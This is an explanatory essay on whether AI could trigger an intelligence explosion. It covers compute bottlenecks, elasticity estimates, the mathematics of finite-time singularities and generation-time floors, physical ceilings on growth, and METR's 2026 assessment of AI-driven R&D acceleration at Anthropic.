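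| Loop | Main delay | Chance that the loop alone accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Training a new model, about three months | about 50% |
| Chip technology | Refitting factories and printing new chips, many months | about 65% |
| Chip production | Building new factories, years | about 80% |

Forethought expects AI to take over software research first, then chip engineering, then chip production. Software research happens entirely on computers, and AI companies can record their own staff doing it. Chip engineers work outside those companies, pass much of their knowledge from master to apprentice, and run experiments in the physical world. Chip production needs capable robots, which have been slow to arrive.

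The loops can produce three kinds of explosion. A software explosion uses only the first loop, an "AI-technology" explosion uses the first two, and a "full-stack" explosion uses all three. Forethought puts the chance that the explosion would accelerate at about 75 percent for AI-technology and about 90 percent for full-stack. These estimates are very rough, and they apply only if AI has already taken over the work and neither regulation nor conflict gets in the way.

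An explosion in software alone could happen soonest, but it is also the most likely to fizzle out, because the slower loops through chip research and chip production have higher returns. Doubling all the inputs to chip research has historically produced about five doublings of performance per dollar. That leaves a wide margin above the one-for-one return an explosion needs, even if AI contributes only the thinking. In chip production, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, so any improvement in their design raises the return above one for one, unless raw materials run short.

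### Why experiments could hold research back

Testing a new training method requires training a model with it, so a million AI researchers sharing a fixed stock of chips would have to take turns. They could cut waste from their experiments, but only once, and later ideas would need more experiments than earlier ones. Experiments already dominate research budgets. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI that final training runs took only 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024.

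The strength of this objection depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how well one input can replace another. If compute becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to labour and companies respond by using 2 percent more compute per researcher, the elasticity is 2. Tadepalli's σ is a quantity of the same kind, but it relates research tasks to one another, whereas here σ relates research labour to compute. With equal weights on the two inputs, the standard formula is

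F = [½K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where F is research output, K is compute for experiments and L is research labour, from people or AI. Suppose K and L both start at 1, and L then rises to 1,000 while K stays fixed. At an elasticity of 0.5, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is −1, and output is 1/(0.5 + 0.0005), or about 2. At an elasticity of 2, the exponent is ½, and output is (0.5 + 0.5 × 31.6)², or about 266. At exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of K × L, which gives about 32.

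| Elasticity | Labour up 10-fold | Labour up 1,000-fold | Labour up 100,000-fold | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | none |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | about 25,000 | none |

If the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour is below 1 and compute is fixed, adding labour cannot raise output past a ceiling. That ceiling depends on the weights given to compute and labour, which nobody has measured well. At an elasticity of 0.5, the ceiling would be 4 if the weight on compute were one quarter instead of one half.

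The elasticity also changes the condition for acceleration. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out three cases. If the elasticity is above 1, r must still exceed 1. If it is exactly 1, r times labour's weight must exceed 1, so with equal weights r must exceed 2. If it is below 1, extra AI labour eventually stops helping, and an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as algorithms improve. If ideas did get easier to find, human researchers could produce an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

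Even the middle case is demanding, because labour gets a weight of only one third if compute takes about two thirds of research spending, as Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimate in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. That weight lowers their central estimate of r for language models from 1.89 to 0.63, and their estimates for other fields also fall below 1. The figure of 1.2 that Davidson and Houlden use doesn't need the same cut, since it is already meant to count thinking alone.

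### One dataset, two opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu also tried to measure the elasticity at AI companies. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They took headcounts from a business database, wages from company accounts and job postings, and the price of compute from the rental rates of the chips each company probably used. If companies keep their costs as low as they can, then

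ln(K/L) = σ ln(w/p) + a constant

where w is the wage and p is the price of compute. The slope of this line is the elasticity, and in their baseline it came out at 2.58. Research labour would then replace compute very easily.

In a second version, researchers need experiments close to the size of the best current models. The number of such experiments a company can run is its research compute divided by the compute of a full training run. Adding training compute to the equation gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without more experiments.

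The results differ because one version tracks the price of a unit of compute and the other tracks the price of a full-sized experiment. Companies spent a growing share of their research money on compute. Each unit of compute was getting cheaper relative to wages, and when buyers shift their budget toward the cheaper input, they are substituting it for the other. But training runs were growing faster than compute was getting cheaper. If the price of compute falls tenfold while a full-sized run grows a hundredfold, each full-sized experiment costs ten times as much. Buyers who spend a growing share on something that keeps getting more expensive probably can't do without it.

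Neither number is very reliable. If the baseline were right, adding training compute should not have changed the answer. The baseline estimate also falls to 0.89, on the other side of the threshold, when Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of compute differently. The second version has a worse problem, because they had no data on research compute and assumed a one-to-three ratio of research to training compute at every company in every year. This assumption makes the number of full-sized experiments constant. You's estimate for OpenAI implies a ratio of nine to one. A different constant ratio would not change the elasticity, but one that varied over the decade could change it a great deal. A year later Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, called the findings inconclusive.

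### Davidson's reply

Epoch AI has made the objection using data from the rest of the economy. In US manufacturing, the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is about 0.7, which by the formula above would cap research at five or six times its present pace. Tom Davidson replies in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that such figures are weak evidence about AI research. Economists estimate them from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, but an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. The estimates also measure the effect of hiring more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, perhaps because firms have time to reorganise around whatever they have most of. Fast-thinking AI might reorganise research in weeks.

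Davidson's best argument is that a fixed stock of chips can still run a growing number of experiments. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. A sceptic can reply that only experiments near the frontier count. Davidson responds that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments has fallen for ten years, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed.

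He also considers a maximum speed-up of less than 10 times implausible, because an unlimited supply of superhuman researchers could stop bad experiments early, learn more from small ones and optimise every piece of code. Economists' estimates of the elasticity imply a maximum of between 2 and 100 times. He concludes that the elasticity probably lies between about 0.83 and 1, so compute would not become a bottleneck until research labour had grown by several orders of magnitude. He still gives only a 10 to 40 percent chance that software alone could raise effective training compute (chips multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) 100,000-fold within a year.

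The argument from the past decade is weaker than it looks, because total compute rose every year even as near-frontier experiments became scarcer. We therefore can't tell from that record what researchers would achieve if compute stopped rising. The table above also casts doubt on the claim that the constraint would bind late. At the bottom of Davidson's range, a tenfold rise in labour gives almost as much output as at an elasticity of 1, but a thousandfold rise gives only a third as much. Still, ten times the output would be an enormous change. An elasticity slightly below 1 allows a large speed-up but prevents it from sustaining itself.

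### How far judgment can stretch a chip

Davidson's reply assumes that better researchers get more out of each experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured this directly in *TasteVal*, which gave AI models eight open-ended problems in AI research. The tested model only designed experiments and interpreted the results. A second model, the same in every run, wrote the code and ran it on one Nvidia H100 chip for up to 40 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions and used the best human attempt at each problem as the baseline.

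The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as compute-efficient as the experts (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). In this narrow setting, better judgment had the same effect as 2.3 times as much chip time. The multiplier has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But the quality of the final result, regardless of the compute used, has doubled only every 14.6 months and shows no acceleration. Models now match an expert's result much sooner than they used to, but their advantage at the end of the 40 hours is growing far more slowly.

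The benefit of more thinking was less clear. Jaffe and Sherburn made an older model, Opus 5.0, keep reasoning while it waited for results. This made it 1.38 times as compute-efficient and raised the total cost by 53 percent, but the confidence interval for the efficiency figure runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no gain. None of the models' 540 final submissions contained a component that was new to the literature. Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar pattern in a METR experiment on speeding up the training of a small language model, where AI agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run.

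Compute isn't the main limit for some of today's research agents. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) describes a test in which OpenAI's Codex agent repeated eight research projects on much faster chips. Its papers' average score from an automated reviewer fell from 4.51 to 4.26, and the researchers blamed poor experiment design. Such an agent could improve a lot through better judgment before it needs more chips.

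All of this favours Davidson's view of the early stages. We can infer much less from it about the later ones, because a factor of 2.3 is far below a thousand, and the TasteVal problems need only one chip and come with a quick, reliable score. Frontier research often has neither advantage. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of the problems, the multipliers of the two models they tested fell by roughly half, though with so few problems the drop was not statistically significant.

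### How much past progress depended on more compute

A better algorithm may also help little until someone uses it to train a larger model. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), a widely used study, judged this effect negligible. It found that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, a gain that forecasters often treat as separate from the growth of compute.

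Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reproduce the gain by experiment. They removed modern features from a small language model and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same accuracy. Together, all the features they tested, including the transformer design, cut the compute needed by a factor of only 7.9 at small scale.

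Most of the missing gain seems to come from algorithms that help more as models grow. Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs, the type of network that transformers replaced. The transformer's advantage was about 8-fold at a low level of accuracy and 29-fold at a higher one. Extending the trend to the compute that notable models typically used in 2023 gives a 352-fold advantage. A better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data adds a factor of 3.7. Together, these two changes make up 88 percent, on a logarithmic scale, of the 3,360-fold gain that the study can account for. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), drawing on a review of individual algorithms and small-scale tests, similarly found that the most important advances tended to depend on compute.

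The exact figures are shaky. The largest model in the comparison had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), so the 352-fold figure is extrapolated far beyond the data. The study also stops in 2023, before developers began training models to reason at length. But it undermines the habit of assuming that algorithmic progress would continue at its historical rate on a fixed stock of chips.

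The best evidence on the other side comes from Barnett (2025), *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, which examined 36 innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers could have developed about half of them with no more than eight H100 chips. But Barnett counts only the experiments in the published papers, not failures or later tests at full scale. Excluding innovations that needed almost no compute, the compute used to develop new ones has also been growing about 2.5-fold a year.

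Both findings can be true. The transformer's inventors, for example, trained all their models on a single machine with eight chips, but most of the benefit appeared only when companies built models thousands of times larger. AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips could probably keep making discoveries, but they might get less out of each one than human researchers did while the supply of compute was growing.

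Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the worst case with a formula in which capability C equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T stays at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising A further has no effect. They add that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large scales because they expected compute to keep growing. If compute stopped growing, researchers would look for algorithms that make better use of what they had, as university laboratories already do. Nobody has tested this at a leading company, which would have to give up compute to find out. Ho and Whitfill propose a smaller test, in which research teams would receive randomly chosen compute budgets.

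A software explosion on existing chips therefore remains possible but unproven. Large early gains look plausible because models are quickly getting better at choosing experiments. The case for acceleration through many further orders of magnitude depends on an elasticity that nobody has measured reliably, and on algorithms continuing to yield gains without larger training runs.

### Limits on the slower loops

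The two hardware loops are not limited by a fixed stock of chips, but they face other constraints. A chip factory takes years to build, and essential parts of the supply chain are in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, so no single company or government controls the whole loop. AI might shorten the delays by designing better tools and construction methods, but the first cycle would have to run at roughly today's speed.

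Money and electricity are also limits. Spending on AI chips can't grow at its recent rate for another decade without taking an impossible share of the world economy. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies pay for most of their research with investors' money, so the supply of compute could fall if investors lost confidence, even while the technology was improving. They list power and local opposition among the likely constraints on further growth. In the first three months of 2026, developers cancelled at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States because of local opposition.

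Economic growth could loosen some of these limits. If better AI raises output and companies spend part of the extra income on chips, compute becomes part of the feedback loop. This has already happened inside individual companies, whose revenue pays for more hardware. But steady exponential growth in chips would not cause an explosion by itself. If experiments are the bottleneck and compute keeps doubling at regular intervals, software progress also settles into a regular doubling time. It would accelerate only if AI sped up the growth of compute.

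A limit on one of the three loops need not limit the others, though people on both sides often assume it does. A shortage of power stations slows chip production but doesn't stop AI from improving software on the chips already running. A shortage of compute for experiments could stop a software explosion, but more and better chips would relieve that shortage. Forethought describes a "bumpy" path on which software improves about a thousandfold and then stalls, and AI progress picks up again only after AI has begun to improve chips and factories. During the stall, an observer could easily conclude that no intelligence explosion was coming.

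## Testing the endpoint: does ever-faster growth have to reach infinity?

In the simplest models of self-improvement, a loop that keeps speeding up reaches infinity on a definite date. The equation that defines r, the returns to software research, gives this result whenever r is above 1. In the earlier example with r at 2, ten doublings of efficiency take about 56 months, and if the equation held forever, infinitely many doublings would fit into 64 months, which no machine could achieve. But the infinity might come from the choice of equation rather than from the loop itself, in which case the loop could accelerate a great deal without heading for infinity.

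### Four years to infinity

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), Ray Solomonoff, an American pioneer of machine learning, worked out what would happen once machines could do computer science as well as people. The cost of computing was then halving about every four years. He assumed that this pace depended on the size of the computer science community, so a community twice as large would halve the cost in two years. Cheaper computing would in turn let a fixed budget add artificial scientists faster:

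dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

Here c is the size of the community, counting people and machines, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is yearly spending, scaled so that R = 1 buys the equivalent of the whole human community in a year at the starting price. A is 0.173, which makes the cost of computing power halve every four years if c stays at 1.

The community becomes infinitely large after 4.62 years if R is 1, after 11.11 years if R is 0.1, and after 21.51 years if R is 0.01. Cutting the budget by 99 percent delays this by only about 17 years. Solomonoff wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations no longer hold, and for the 11-year case he predicted only that the community would grow at least a hundredfold.

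The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) gives a simpler version in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Suppose AI does all the work behind chip progress, and the first doubling of chip speed takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on. The times add up to four years, when speed becomes infinite. On this schedule the twentieth doubling takes two minutes, which is too short to manufacture new chips.

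In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Hans Moravec (1999) first assumed that each new piece of knowledge multiplies the speed of computers. He decided this was too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete. But when he assumed instead that total computing power grows only as the square of knowledge, the equations still went to infinity. When he made computing power merely proportional to knowledge, they gave exponential growth.

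The chip example has the same threshold. If the second generation of machines is 4 times as fast as the first, the third 9 times and the tenth 100 times, the generations take 2 years, then 6 months, then less than 3 months, and infinitely many of them fit into about 3.3 years. If those generations are only 2, 3 and 10 times as fast as the first, the total time grows without limit, though slowly. The first million generations would take about 29 years.

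### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

When a quantity grows at a rate proportional to some power of itself, any power above 1 makes it reach infinity in a finite time. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, showed that this time gets longer as the power approaches 1. In suitable units, the quantity reaches infinity at time 1 with a power of 2, at time 10 with a power of 1.1, and at time 100 with a power of 1.01. This makes it look as if all super-exponential growth must reach infinity in a finite time.

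It doesn't, because growth can follow other formulas. Ord starts from the general case, in which A grows at some rate f(A) that depends only on A. A small gain dA then takes a time of dA/f(A), and adding up all the gains gives

time to infinity = ∫ dA/f(A), from the starting level to ∞

The model has a finite-time singularity if this total is finite. The total is finite when f(A) is A raised to any power above 1, but not when f(A) = A log A, even though A log A also grows faster than A. In the latter case, writing B for log A turns the equation into dB/dt = B, so log A grows exponentially and A grows double-exponentially.

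The difference is easier to see in doubling times. Suppose the first doubling takes a year under both rules. With a power of 1.1, each doubling takes 93 percent as long as the last, and all of them together take just under 15 years. With A log A, the doublings take 12 months, 7 months, 5 months and so on. These times shrink much faster at first, but by a smaller percentage each time. After 14 years, the power rule has produced 40 doublings and A log A has produced 16,383. In the next 11 months, growth under the power rule overtakes growth under A log A and reaches infinity.

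Ord thinks A log A could arise if the two factors have different sources. If A is the number of AI researchers, and each one's contribution grows with the logarithm of the number of colleagues they can learn from, total progress is proportional to A log A. He admits that this requires growth to fall within a narrow range. Raising the logarithm to any power above 1 makes growth reach infinity in finite time again, and if ideas get harder to find, growth could easily be slower than A log A.

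### Kurzweil's finite Singularity

Kurzweil had already proposed this in 2003, in an exchange with Vinge and Moravec. He argued that doubling the number of users makes a network only slightly more valuable to each of them, so the total value of a network with n users grows as n log n. According to Ord, Kurzweil preferred this form because it avoids an infinity, which he found "hard to explain" in a finite world.

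Kurzweil takes the same position in *The Singularity Is Near*. Its *Epilogue* (2005) gives limits of about 10⁴² calculations per second for a one-kilogram computer and 10⁹⁰ for the universe. He then speculates that a civilization able to create new universes could eventually exceed any finite level, and compares this to a mathematical singularity. The comparison is wrong because even exponential growth eventually exceeds any finite level, whereas a finite-time singularity does so before a fixed date.

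Kurzweil's equations are less secure than his conclusion, because they omit the feedback from better computing to investment that he believes in. Sandberg points out that any such feedback would make the equations behave like a power above 1 and reach infinity. Logarithmic feedback is an exception, since it would give A log A again.

Kurzweil and the followers of Good disagree less about the endpoint than their reputations suggest. Kurzweil, who popularised the word "Singularity", rejects infinite growth. Researchers who model intelligence explosions often use equations that go to infinity, but Ord is not sure that any of them expect infinite growth in reality.

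### Why the length of the loop matters

The equations so far have no delays, so every improvement immediately helps to produce the next. But developers have to design, train and install a new system before it can help build its successor. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. He compares this feedback process to a microphone 30 metres from its loudspeaker. The sound gets louder in steps of about a tenth of a second, because it takes that long to reach the microphone. A smooth equation describes such short steps well, but the steps in AI development can last months or years.

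Suppose A starts at 2 and grows at a yearly rate of A squared. If growth is continuous, A reaches infinity after six months. If the gains arrive only once a year, A goes from 2 to 6, 42, 1,806, about 3.3 million and, after five years, more than 10 trillion. This is far faster than exponential growth, but A is finite every year, and it would be under any formula for the yearly gain.

An infinity therefore requires generation times that shrink toward zero. Ord proves that capability becomes infinite in finite time if, and only if, two conditions hold:

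- The generation times shrink fast enough that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total. He calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher who divided a finite journey into infinitely many steps.
- The gains, added up over infinitely many loops, exceed every finite level. He calls this the boundlessness condition.

If the first condition fails, only finitely many loops can finish before any given date, and since each adds a finite amount, capability is still finite on that date. If the second fails, capability never passes a certain level, however many loops finish. If both hold, infinitely many loops finish by a certain date, and capability passes every level before then.

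Easily meeting one condition doesn't make up for failing the other. In one of Ord's examples, each loop multiplies A by 2 to the power A. Starting from 1, A goes to 2, 8 and 2,048, and the next value has 620 digits. But the generation times shrink only as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, which add up to infinity, so A never becomes infinite. In his other example, the gains shrink as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, but the generation times shrink slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01. If the first loop takes a year, A becomes infinite after about 101 years.

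Forecasters usually report doubling times, which combine the length of a loop with the gain it produces. Suppose a company releases a new model every month, and successive models bring one doubling, then two, then four. The doubling time falls toward zero, but each loop still takes a month, so growth never reaches infinity. Rising growth rates therefore don't imply an infinity. If some measure of AI grew by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after, and the pattern continued, it would rise about 310-fold in a year. Its growth would be super-exponential, but it would never reach infinity.

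### Putting a floor under the generation time

Suppose that in the chip example no generation can take less than a month. The first five doublings take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, or 46.5 months in total. The sixth would have taken about three weeks but now takes a month, as does every later one. Growth is then exponential, with speed doubling 12 times a year, a 4,096-fold increase. At the end of year 4, when speed becomes infinite in the original model, speed in this model is 64 times its starting level. Two years later it is about a billion times its starting level.

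The table shows the same calculation with other floors.

| Shortest possible generation | Acceleration ends after | Yearly growth from then on |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 45 months | 16-fold |
| 1 month | 46.5 months | 4,096-fold |
| 1 week | about 47.6 months | about 4.5 × 10¹⁵-fold |
| 1 day | less than two days short of 48 months | about 7.5 × 10¹⁰⁹-fold |

The floor has little effect on when acceleration ends but a very large effect on how fast growth is afterwards. Growth at the rates in the last two rows would almost immediately run into some other limit, so those rows are not realistic forecasts.

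The shortest possible generation time is uncertain. Ord thinks generation times range from seconds, for an AI that rewrites the software tools around it, to decades, for a successor to today's chip-printing machines. The fastest loops improve only a small part of the system and would probably run out of gains unless the slower ones kept up. Physics also sets a minimum, but a very low one. Sandberg (2018) found that computation is far from its physical speed limits, while communication and sensing have already reached theirs. Light crosses a 300-metre building in a microsecond, so training, testing and manufacturing would limit generation times long before physics did.

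The time it takes to train a model is the obvious candidate for a limit on how fast AI software can improve. *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson at Forethought, assumed that a leading training run takes three months. Developers can shorten a run by giving up some capability. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can train an equally capable model in half the time instead of a better one in the same time. Davidson estimated that software efficiency would have to double about five times before the pace of progress doubled if no retraining were needed, and six times if it were, because one doubling would go into shorter runs.

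This simple calculation suggests a delay of about 20 percent, but Davidson's other model gives a much longer one. If training runs still take 100 days when AI takes over the research, software goes to infinity in about 16 months instead of 5. If companies have already cut runs to 30 days, software gets there in about 10 months. So generation time could matter a good deal to anyone trying to prepare, even if it doesn't stop the acceleration. These results reach infinity only if training runs can keep getting shorter indefinitely, which requires splitting the work among ever more chips. Ord expects training times to reach a minimum, and I see no good reason to doubt him.

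### From one exponential to another

If generation times do have a floor, and each loop improves AI by about the same proportion, Ord expects an explosion to go through four phases:

1. People do the research, and AI improves exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI takes over more of the work and the generation time falls, so growth is super-exponential.
3. The generation time reaches its minimum, and growth is exponential again at a much faster, machine-driven pace.
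4. AI approaches some ceiling, and growth levels off.

The third phase depends on the assumption that each loop's gain is proportional to the current level. If each loop added only a fixed amount, growth would become linear. If the proportional gain per loop kept rising, growth would stay super-exponential but still wouldn't reach infinity.

Economic history offers a loose precedent for growth that speeds up without becoming infinite. Sandberg describes how the economist Robin Hanson fitted two million years of world output with three exponential periods. Output doubled every 224,000 years among hunters, every 909 years among farmers and every 6.3 years in the industrial era, with a rapid transition between periods. Three periods are too few to establish a rule, but they show that growth can speed up more than a hundredfold and then settle at a new steady rate.

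### Where the growth could stop

Several limits could set the ceiling for the last phase. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world and couldn't predict chaotic systems. Ord lists lower ceilings set by the available energy and matter, silicon chips, neural networks, and gaps in the training data. An explosion could also stall earlier because of a flaw in the AI that started it. Different explosions might therefore end at different levels, and the result would not necessarily be all-knowing or perfectly rational.

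Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) gives rough estimates of three of these ceilings, in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of effective compute.

| Source of growth | Room left | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Software | about 12 | 5 to match the brain's efficiency at learning, plus 4 to 10 for better data and algorithms than the brain has |
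| Chip technology | about 6 | the minimum energy that physics requires to erase a bit of information |
| Chip production | about 5 on Earth, 14 with all the Sun's energy | more solar power, and a larger share of it for AI |

The software figure is the least certain. It assumes that one operation in a future AI model would be as useful as one in a human brain, and the range behind it is 9 to 15. The chip figure is more certain, though designs that avoid erasing information might exceed it.

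Even rough ceilings suggest that the fast phase could be short. A limit of six orders of magnitude allows a millionfold increase, or about 20 doublings. If that limit applied to speed in the chip example, with its one-month floor, the machine-driven exponential would last only 15 months and end just over five years after the start.

Training data might set a lower limit. In *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion*, Forethought accepts that AI above the human level could no longer rely on human experts for better data, and that this would slow progress, but argues that reinforcement learning already produces data of superhuman quality. This is a good argument for games and mathematics, where a computer can check the result, but it is less convincing for fields without such a check.

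Ceilings also limit what anyone can learn from measuring r. Whether a model reaches infinity depends on how it behaves at every level of A, but researchers can measure only a small range. Ord therefore treats an r above 1 as only weak evidence for an explosion. He recommends also tracking how r changes and how far generation times can fall, and suggests that governments might require leading companies to report the latter.

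### When the infinity is in the measure

A quantity can become infinite without anything remarkable happening. Suppose an AI system completes 90 percent of its tasks correctly, and its success rate rises by one percentage point a year. The average number of tasks per failure starts at 10, reaches 20 after five years and 100 after nine, and becomes infinite after ten. This growth is hyperbolic, but the infinite value means only that the system has stopped making mistakes on tasks of that kind.

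Ord borrows a distinction from physics between infinities that come from the choice of coordinates and those that remain when the coordinates change. In 1916 Karl Schwarzschild's equations for a black hole contained an infinity at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that it came from his coordinates. The infinity at the centre remained when they changed coordinates. METR's time horizon could produce an infinity that comes from the choice of measure, because a system with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable on the sort of task METR tests but might still be poor at learning new skills or at original work.

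Changing the scale is less of a problem, because a quantity and its logarithm either both become infinite or both stay finite. The dispute over whether chess programs have improved linearly or exponentially therefore does not affect whether they are heading for infinity. It does affect whether their growth counts as super-exponential, since the logarithm of a double exponential is a plain exponential.

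### Explosions without infinity

Some economists have used the impossibility of infinite knowledge to rule out accelerating growth. Sandberg describes a paper that rejects every power above 1 because knowledge would become infinite at some future date, and every power below 1 because knowledge would have started from nothing at some past date, which leaves only exponential growth. He objects that a model doesn't have to hold for all time to be useful. Newton's theory of gravity also produces infinities, and nobody rejects it for that reason.

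Several researchers found that world population followed a hyperbola closely until about 1970, when it fell below the curve. Population never came near infinity, but its growth rate had been rising for centuries. Anyone who had dismissed the hyperbola as physically impossible would have missed that rise, which was the most important fact about population growth.

An AI explosion could likewise end long before growth became infinite and still change a great deal. It would not have to accelerate for long. If AI made research ten times faster and the pace then stayed constant, each year would bring as much progress as a decade did before, and Ord thinks that alone could be dangerously fast.

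## Reading the evidence from 2026: is AI progress already feeding on itself?

An intelligence explosion would be under way long before anything became infinite, so its early stages should be measurable. Anyone who says that AI progress already feeds on itself needs more evidence than one fast year. They have to show that progress has sped up, that AI caused the speed-up, and that the effect is strong enough to keep going even if labs stop adding staff and chips.

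A doubled pace need not be the start of a runaway, but it sounds like one, so people often skip the last step. If each improvement leads to half of another, the chain dies out, and each improvement from new staff and chips yields two in total, counting itself. Progress rises to twice its old pace and then gets no faster. In general, if each improvement leads to s more and s is below 1, the pace eventually rises by a factor of 1/(1 − s). Self-sustaining acceleration requires an s above 1, so a loop with half the necessary strength could double the pace.

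### What METR measured at Anthropic

The best evidence comes from METR, the nonprofit behind the time-horizon curve. Between August 12 and October 29, 2026, METR had a team at Anthropic equivalent to two and a half full-time staff. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal records of benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no pay for such work, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

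METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a pace as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times the earlier rate would not have surprised the evaluators.

The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI designed the index to combine many benchmarks into one score. A single benchmark can't track progress for long, because early models fail nearly all of it and later ones pass nearly all of it, so the index places easy and hard benchmarks on a common scale. Its points are arbitrary units, but so far they have closely tracked the logarithm of training compute. Cunningham and colleagues use a slope of about 15 points for each tenfold increase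 in training compute.

Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which is almost no acceleration, to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well.

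The case for a lasting change of pace depends heavily on models that Anthropic has never released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that someone looking only at public models could see an unchanged pace apart from a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Such a jump might not last. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the Mythos result, suggests that the model may have used more compute than the trend predicts, and that Anthropic may tune its models to its internal benchmarks. Adding the newer unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9 and made a lasting change of pace more plausible.

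When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look too steep, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would distort a comparison that mixes companies. Anthropic also seems to have had a fairly slow period before late 2025, which would make later progress look faster by contrast. And its models are approaching the maximum scores on its benchmarks, a problem Kinniment and colleagues also found when testing public models.

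Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid speeding up other developers. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, and METR adds that much of it had several plausible interpretations. METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could jeopardise its future access, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic, but to its credit it criticised them anyway. The fairest reading of the public numbers seems to be an acceleration of between 1.4 and 2 times, and the people who saw the redacted evidence mostly favoured the upper end.

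### Did AI cause it?

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before, AI contributed about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, which gives the AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues use in their forecasts. METR thinks that other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began, and that AI became the main cause during 2026.

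The reasons for the 80 percent are mostly redacted. METR does say publicly that it is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, a point Lorica (2026) rightly emphasises in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. That removes the most obvious rival explanation but leaves others. One employee said hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much AI had contributed.

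Brinsa reports more telling testimony from another researcher, who said that coding a single idea used to take a day or two, so people left some experiments undone. Now that AI writes the code, they try far more ideas. This is a believable way for AI to speed up AI research, and it works by helping human researchers. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

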